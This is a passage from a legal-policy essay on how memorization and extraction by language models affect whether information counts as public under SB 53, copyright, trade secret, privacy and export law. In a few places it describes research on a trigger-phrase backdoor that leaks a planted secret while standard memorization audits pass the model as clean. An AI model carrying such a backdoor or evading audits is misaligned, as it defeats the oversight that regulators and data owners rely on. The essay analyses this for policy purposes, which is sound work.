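Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The word "uniquely" makes this standard more favorable to developers than SB 53. If a competitor's model could enable the same scenario, Meta might argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, an argument SB 53 rules out. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the test is whether a model gives people with limited resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, so it emphasizes the harm rather than whether the information is new.

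| Baseline | Does a newly published paper lower the measured risk? | Does a rival's model lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 (OpenAI) | No | No |
| Search engines and textbooks (Anthropic, 2023) | Yes | No |
| "Uniquely enable" (Meta) | Yes | Probably |
| SB 53's exception | Yes, if the form is similar | No |

The answers in the table are inferences from the frameworks' wording. Companies revise these frameworks often and can change their baselines without any change in the law. A developer that uses a more lenient baseline than SB 53 could leave out a risk that the statute covers. Large developers would be wise to list separately the risks they exclude because the information is public, and to name the sources.

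### The library argument

The best argument for the exception is that nobody should be responsible for repeating what any library offers. If a reader misuses a chemistry textbook, neither the library that lent it nor the search engine that found it is to blame. Forcing a model to withhold the book's contents would protect no one, because an attacker could borrow the book. It would also inconvenience students, doctors and safety officers, who vastly outnumber attackers. Without some exception, developers might block discussion of large parts of biology and chemistry.

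This argument is convincing for information that people can easily find and use. It also explains why the exception was more urgent in SB 1047, which could have stopped a release and led to lawsuits over harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. Considering a public textbook in that assessment takes a developer a little time, but the developer can still let its model answer questions.

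The argument that hazardous information is already public elsewhere is weaker when it treats a model as a library, because a model can also read the material for the user, point out errors in it, and explain why the user's last attempt failed. That makes it more like a consultant, and few people would say that a consultant who helps build a weapon has added nothing because the textbooks were public. The Supreme Court made a related point about criminal records in *Reporters Committee*, when it distinguished scattered public files from a summary that brings them together.

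Critics could object to the exception even for exact copies, because a model may bring an obscure document to millions of people who would never have looked for it. That is a reason to interpret "publicly accessible" carefully, but probably not to abolish the exception. The exception can be limited to documents that are easy to find, since the model's wide reach changes little for those.

The exception is therefore defensible as long as developers apply it only to information and not to assistance. A sensible test is whether the outside source would give the same person roughly the same help as the model. The exception would then cover a model that only restates an ordinary encyclopedia article, but not one that tells the user which published specialist papers to trust and how to combine them.

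### The scattered procedure

SB 53 is irrelevant to most procedures. If the scattered steps describe a better way to dye cloth, for example, a model can assemble them freely. The statute could matter if the complete procedure would be expert-level assistance with one of the weapons it lists.

Each step is publicly accessible, so a developer would say that the model outputs only public information. The state would answer that no source outside the models offers the combined steps in a similar form. The state's position fits the words of the statute better and has a parallel in patent law, where an invention fails the novelty test only if a single source discloses all of it. The government made a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, that public facts can become dangerous in combination, but it did so to stop a magazine from publishing rather than to require a company to assess a risk.

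Simple arithmetic shows why the assembled form can matter. Suppose the procedure has eight steps, and a determined beginner has an 80% chance of finding and correctly understanding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting all eight right is:

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

If a model raises the chance for each step to 99%, the probability becomes:

0.99⁸ ≈ 92%

The beginner could already manage each step but usually not the whole procedure. The numbers are invented, and a real beginner could go back and correct mistakes. The laboratory trial also shows that correct instructions don't guarantee success.

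A developer that wanted better evidence could run a trial in which three groups attempt a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. The first group would have only the internet. The second would also get a list of the relevant papers, and the third would get the model. If the second group did as well as the third, the model would mainly have saved people the work of searching. If the third did much better, the model would have helped by combining and explaining the papers, which no outside source does, and the developer should not rely on the exception.

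If a scientist published a review article that set out all the steps in order, the review would be an outside source with a similar form, and the exception would then cover the same output from every model. If the journal later withdrew the article and no copies remained, the exception would no longer apply. Filtering the original papers out of the training data would make the model less likely to know the procedure, but a hosted model with a search tool could still find the papers and put the steps together.

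## Four candidate rules tested on the same cases

SB 53 never counts a foundation model as a public source, however many people use it, while the Munich court in *GEMA v Suno* considered the mere possibility of access enough. A legislature could apply either position to every kind of claim, apply one in between, or use different rules for different claims. All four options treat information that people can easily find in a library or on a website as public, but they differ on when a model also makes information public.

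### The rules and who comes close to holding them

Under a possible-access rule, information becomes public when somebody offers the public a model from which it can be extracted. The *Suno* judgment comes closest to this rule. Lemley and Cooper report that the US Copyright Office has taken a related position, that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy. Both were addressing copyright, so any support they give a general rule is inferred. The best argument for the rule is certainty, because the weights stay the same after release and the answer doesn't depend on how skilled or patient a particular user is.

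A realistic-extraction rule counts information as public only if an ordinary seeker could realistically get it out of the model. Reasonable diligence in patent law and "readily ascertainable" in trade secret law are similar standards, but applying them to memorized text is again an inference. Lemley and Cooper predict a similar threshold for copyright, though they would prefer a rule based only on whether a model generates infringing output. The argument for this rule is that "public" should describe what people can actually get. Lemley and Cooper also point out that users are unlikely to make 1,000 attempts to extract something they can already find elsewhere.

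California and New York use an outside-source rule for hazardous information, under which information counts as publicly accessible only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. Neither state has proposed the rule for anything else. Its main advantage is that a developer can't make information public just by training on it. It is also easy to apply, because someone only has to look for the document rather than test a model.

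The remaining option is to use a separate test for each kind of claim. The case for this is that each claim protects something different, whether an author's control over copies, a person's safety from strangers, or a company's lead over its competitors. Nissenbaum's theory of privacy points this way, since it holds that each social context has its own norms. So does an argument by Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues, discussed in Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy". They object that technical guarantees borrowed from privacy research would be too strict for copyright in some respects, because those guarantees would also restrict public-domain works and unprotected ideas. Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, but denies attempting it. Extending the argument to trade secrets and hazardous knowledge is an inference.

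### Results for the four cases

The rules need specific facts to work on. Suppose that anyone can download a model that does the following:

- It reliably returns the novel passage when a user gives the book's title and first sentence.
- It completes the deleted phone number nine times in ten from the 200 tokens that preceded it, but almost never from the owner's name.
- It returns the leaked process document about once in 1,000 attempts at a plain question.
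- It reliably gives the whole scattered procedure in answer to a plain question.

Suppose also that no copies of the deleted page or the forum post survive outside models.

| Case | Possible access | Realistic extraction | Outside source | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel passage | Public | Public | Public | Public, but still under copyright |
| Deleted phone number | Public | Not public | Not public now | Still personal data in the EU; disputed in California |
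| Leaked process document | Public | Probably not public | Not public now | Probably still a trade secret, but probably "published" under the EAR |
| Scattered procedure | Unclear | Public, if assembled answers count | Only the separate steps are public | Probably no longer a trade secret, but not exempt under SB 53 |

The rules agree about the novel, but this settles very little, since the author can still object to a new source of copies.

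The possible-access rule gives the least sensible answer for the phone number, since few people without the page could supply the right 200 tokens. The realistic-extraction rule does better until a later version of the model gives the number to anybody who types the owner's name. The number would then count as public under this rule, and the owner would lose protection at the time strangers started calling.

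The leaked document is a close case under the realistic-extraction rule. At $10 per million tokens, the roughly 3,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost a competitor only about $30. The document is not publicly accessible under this rule only because the few correct outputs would be hard to recognize. A court that counted the cost of the queries but not the work of checking the outputs would find the document publicly accessible.

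No single time standard for the outside-source rule fits both SB 53, where the test is whether information is accessible now, and patent law, where the test is whether it was ever public. Using either test for both would change the result in the area of law that currently uses the other.

The scattered procedure shows a problem with the word "contains" in the possible-access rule. If it means "has memorized", the rule misses the procedure, which never appeared whole in the training data, even though the model gives it to everyone who asks. If it means "could output", the rule covers far too much, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary could output almost any text. Lemley and Cooper make a similar point about Microsoft Word. Word has everything a person needs to produce *Hamlet*, but it makes no sense to say that *Hamlet* is in Word, because the user would have to type the play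 to get it out.

### Ending someone else's protection by training on their data

The possible-access rule would also let a developer take away other people's rights. A company that got hold of a rival's process document could train a small model on many copies of it and release the weights. The document would then count as public, even if nobody else knew what to ask the model.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) describes a model that behaves like an ordinary one on every prompt taken from a document, but outputs the secret part of the document after a special trigger phrase. Only someone who knows the phrase can get the text, so a developer that kept the phrase private would be the only competitor able to read the secret. The rival would still lose its secret, because access is possible.

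A court could stop the developer from relying on its own misconduct, much as the judge in *Netcom* would not have let Dennis Erlich rely on his own improper posts. That would not help the owner against anyone else.

A thief can already destroy a secret deliberately by posting it on a website, but the possible-access rule would create a new risk that a developer could destroy one by accident. A developer that collects billions of pages doesn't know most of what they contain, so it could end the protection of a document that none of its employees had ever read.

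### An answer that keeps changing

Under the realistic-extraction rule, a protected document could be reclassified as public just because someone developed a new extraction method. Lemley and Cooper's test for copies has the same weakness.

Small differences in training may also matter. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction increases sharply with repetition, but that the number of repetitions at which this happens varies substantially across models and training runs. A document could therefore be extractable from one model but not from another that was trained on it equally often.

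This is manageable when the legal test applies as of a fixed date. Suppose a developer released a model in 2025, an inventor filed a patent application in early 2026, and somebody published a new extraction method that summer. A court would ask what a skilled person could have found before the filing date, so the new method would be irrelevant.

It is harder to manage when protection has to continue. With a hosted model, the provider could make a document easy to get by removing a filter, then hard again by restoring it. The owner's trade secret would then depend on the decisions of a company that owes the owner nothing and may compete with it. With an open-weight model, the document will mostly become easier to get, because people keep their copies of the weights while extraction methods improve.

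### Ignoring a model that everybody uses

The outside-source rule avoids both problems but can lead to plainly false conclusions about what the public knows. Suppose millions of people use an open-weight model, and anyone who asks it about a company's process gets an explanation. Every competitor has learned the process this way, but the rule still counts it as secret because no website describes it. A court would bar competitors from using something they all learned from an ordinary tool. Someone could also patent an invention that the public had been reading about for years.

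A single page on an obscure website could count as an outside source, so the rule would give more weight to a page with ten readers than to a model with ten million users. The legal result would also depend on whether any of those users had posted the model's answer online.

SB 53's exclusion produces perverse results when it is used to decide whether a company can sue its competitors or an inventor can get a patent. Those results do not make it a mistake in SB 53, where its main effect is to require a developer to do an extra risk assessment.

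### The cost of separate tests

Keeping separate tests avoids most of these results, but the same file can then count as public under one test and not under another. The EAR could allow the leaked process document to be sent abroad while its owner sues a competitor for using it. If the document also lists an employee's home number, a third test would apply to that line.

Separate tests also let developers make arguments that seem to conflict. A developer might tell a copyright court that nobody can realistically extract a text, and tell a regulator under SB 53 that its model only repeats a public page. Both statements could be true, since the first is about what people can extract from the model and the second is about what is already on the web. But a judge who saw only the word "public" in two decisions could easily apply one to the wrong question.

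The objection is a good reason for courts to say what they mean by "public" each time they use the word. It is a weaker reason to merge the tests, because a shared definition that made "public" easy to prove would still help patent challengers and hurt trade secret owners.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of rule matters less if nobody can prove the facts it requires. Some parties need a lower bound, which a successful extraction gives by showing that people can get at least that much out of the model. Others need an upper bound on what anyone could get, including with prompts and methods that nobody has tried.

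| Claim | Who normally has to prove it | Bound needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains a copy of a book | Copyright owner | Lower |
| The model made a document accessible before a patent filing | Patent challenger | Lower, using prompts a searcher could think of |
| Competitors can't readily get a trade secret from the model | Owner of the secret | Upper |
| The model is anonymous under the GDPR | Developer | Upper |

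Extraction tests suit the first two claims because a method such as the conformal test limits false positives, the mistake a copyright defendant fears. Cooper and colleagues explain that researchers in this field generally prefer to miss some memorization rather than claim too much. That preference is sensible when the result will support an accusation, but wrong when a developer is trying to show that a model is safe, because missed memorization is then the harmful mistake.

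A developer can't fix this by running the same test on more text. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of the books in Books3 took more than a year of computing time on graphics processors, and Books3 is only a small part of Llama's training data. Even a complete test would cover only the prompts and methods the developer used.

The owner of a trade secret also has to prove a negative. In a US civil case, the owner generally needs to show only that competitors more likely than not couldn't readily get the information. A court might reasonably accept a failed week-long attempt by skilled people who had never seen the document as enough. The EDPB's standard is much harder to meet, because the likelihood of extraction must be insignificant for every person in the training data.

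### Differential privacy as an upper bound

Differential privacy is the best-developed way to get an upper bound. It is a mathematical guarantee that any one piece of training data has only a limited effect on the finished model. During training, software caps the influence of each piece and adds random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) measures how much influence remains, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. A second number, delta (δ), allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails. For someone trying to extract a secret:

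Chance of success ≤ e^ε × (chance of guessing the secret from everything else the person knows) + δ

Che and colleagues show that this limit holds however many prompts the person tries, as long as they end up with a fixed number of guesses. No extraction test can provide that guarantee. Che and colleagues also show that the limit can't be tightened in general, because some training methods reach it.

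*VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open-weight model with one billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose the page with the phone number fell within one sequence and a snooper knew the area code. A blind guess would have about a one in 10 million chance of being right. Since e² is about 7.4, access to the model could raise that to at most about 7.4 in 10 million. A snooper who called 3,000 numbers would have at most a 0.22% chance of reaching the right person, compared with 0.03% without the model.

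Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. VaultGemma's developers counted repeated sequences separately, and their sampling could include the same document up to seven times. With seven copies, ε is effectively multiplied by seven:

e^(7 × 2) × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 12%

The 12% figure is an upper limit for a single guess, not a prediction. The developers tested about a million training samples and detected no memorization. But if a regulator asked for a guarantee rather than a test result, 12% would hardly count as insignificant.

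The guarantee is also weak for text that people can already guess. *Beyond Indistinguishability* points out that differential privacy limits how much a model increases the chance of producing a text, but not the chance itself, which may already be high for a famous line from a novel. Differential privacy therefore suits a phone number that appeared once much better than a passage that thousands of websites quote.

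It also greatly reduces performance. VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.24, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.75. A developer of a leading model would be unlikely to accept that loss just to prove that the model is anonymous. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) argues that weaker guarantees might be enough when the developer knows in advance what it has to protect. That could help a company that trains a model on its own files, but not someone whose number is on one page among billions.

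Cohen proves that differential privacy protects careful users from accidentally copying copyrighted work if each work's protected expression appears in at most one training item. Parodies and licensed adaptations count as repeats. Cohen thinks experts could assemble tens of thousands of items that meet this condition, but calls it "hopeless" to do the same for the data needed to train a large model from scratch.

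An earlier proposal, near access-freeness, needed no such noise. It limits how much more likely a model is to produce something similar to a work than a model trained without that work. Cohen proves that a model can meet this standard and still let a user recover training text word for word, because the limit applies to one prompt at a time and a user can send many.

### Limits for named texts, and records of removal

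*Beyond Indistinguishability* proposes a more direct upper bound for hosted models. The developer lists the texts it wants to protect and calculates the minimum number of attempts it would take, on average, to extract any passage of a given length from them.

The calculation uses the rank of each correct token among the model's predictions. A token in third place can't have a probability above one third, because two others are at least as likely. If each of a phone number's ten digits is a separate token in third place, the chance of generating the whole number is at most (1/3)¹⁰, so a user would need at least 59,049 attempts on average. This minimum holds for any of the usual sampling settings.

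However, the limit doesn't cover every prompt, because it assumes that the best prompt is all the text before the passage. That prompt did best in the paper's experiments, but nobody has proved that it always will. The calculation also covers only sampling one token at a time, not the beam search that people can run on an open-weight model. It works only for texts on the list, so it can't show that a model is anonymous for people the developer didn't think to include.

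Developers often rely on audits that take less work, which check whether a model predicts a training document unusually well. These can fail badly. In experiments with billion-parameter models, Che and colleagues used a single prompt to recover a planted text word for word from a model that standard audits had passed as clean. Their method requires control of the training run, so we can infer little about honest developers from their results. But a regulator should not accept such an audit from a developer with a reason to cheat.

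A record that the developer removed a text before training would be simpler evidence, because a model can't memorize a text that was not in its training data in any form. For a phone number, the developer can search the training data for the digits and keep a log of what it deleted. For the process document, the developer would also have to find near-copies, since a model can learn a text from those. The company would have to show the developer what to look for. Removing a whole subject is less conclusive. Although its filters succeeded, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calls managing the risks of open-weight models fundamentally challenging, partly because those risks depend on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control.

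Records can also show whether a particular document affected a model. Che and colleagues prove that querying a single released model is not always enough to determine this, because two training runs can produce identical models for different reasons. Usually only the developer has the data needed to tell.

That is a strong reason to make the developer prove that its model is safe or anonymous, and to make it open its records when someone else has the burden of proof. Cohen's proposal for copyright is similar. When a user's output copies a protected work, the provider would pay if the work appeared too often in its training data. Experts for both sides could check that in the data without having to agree on what the model contains.
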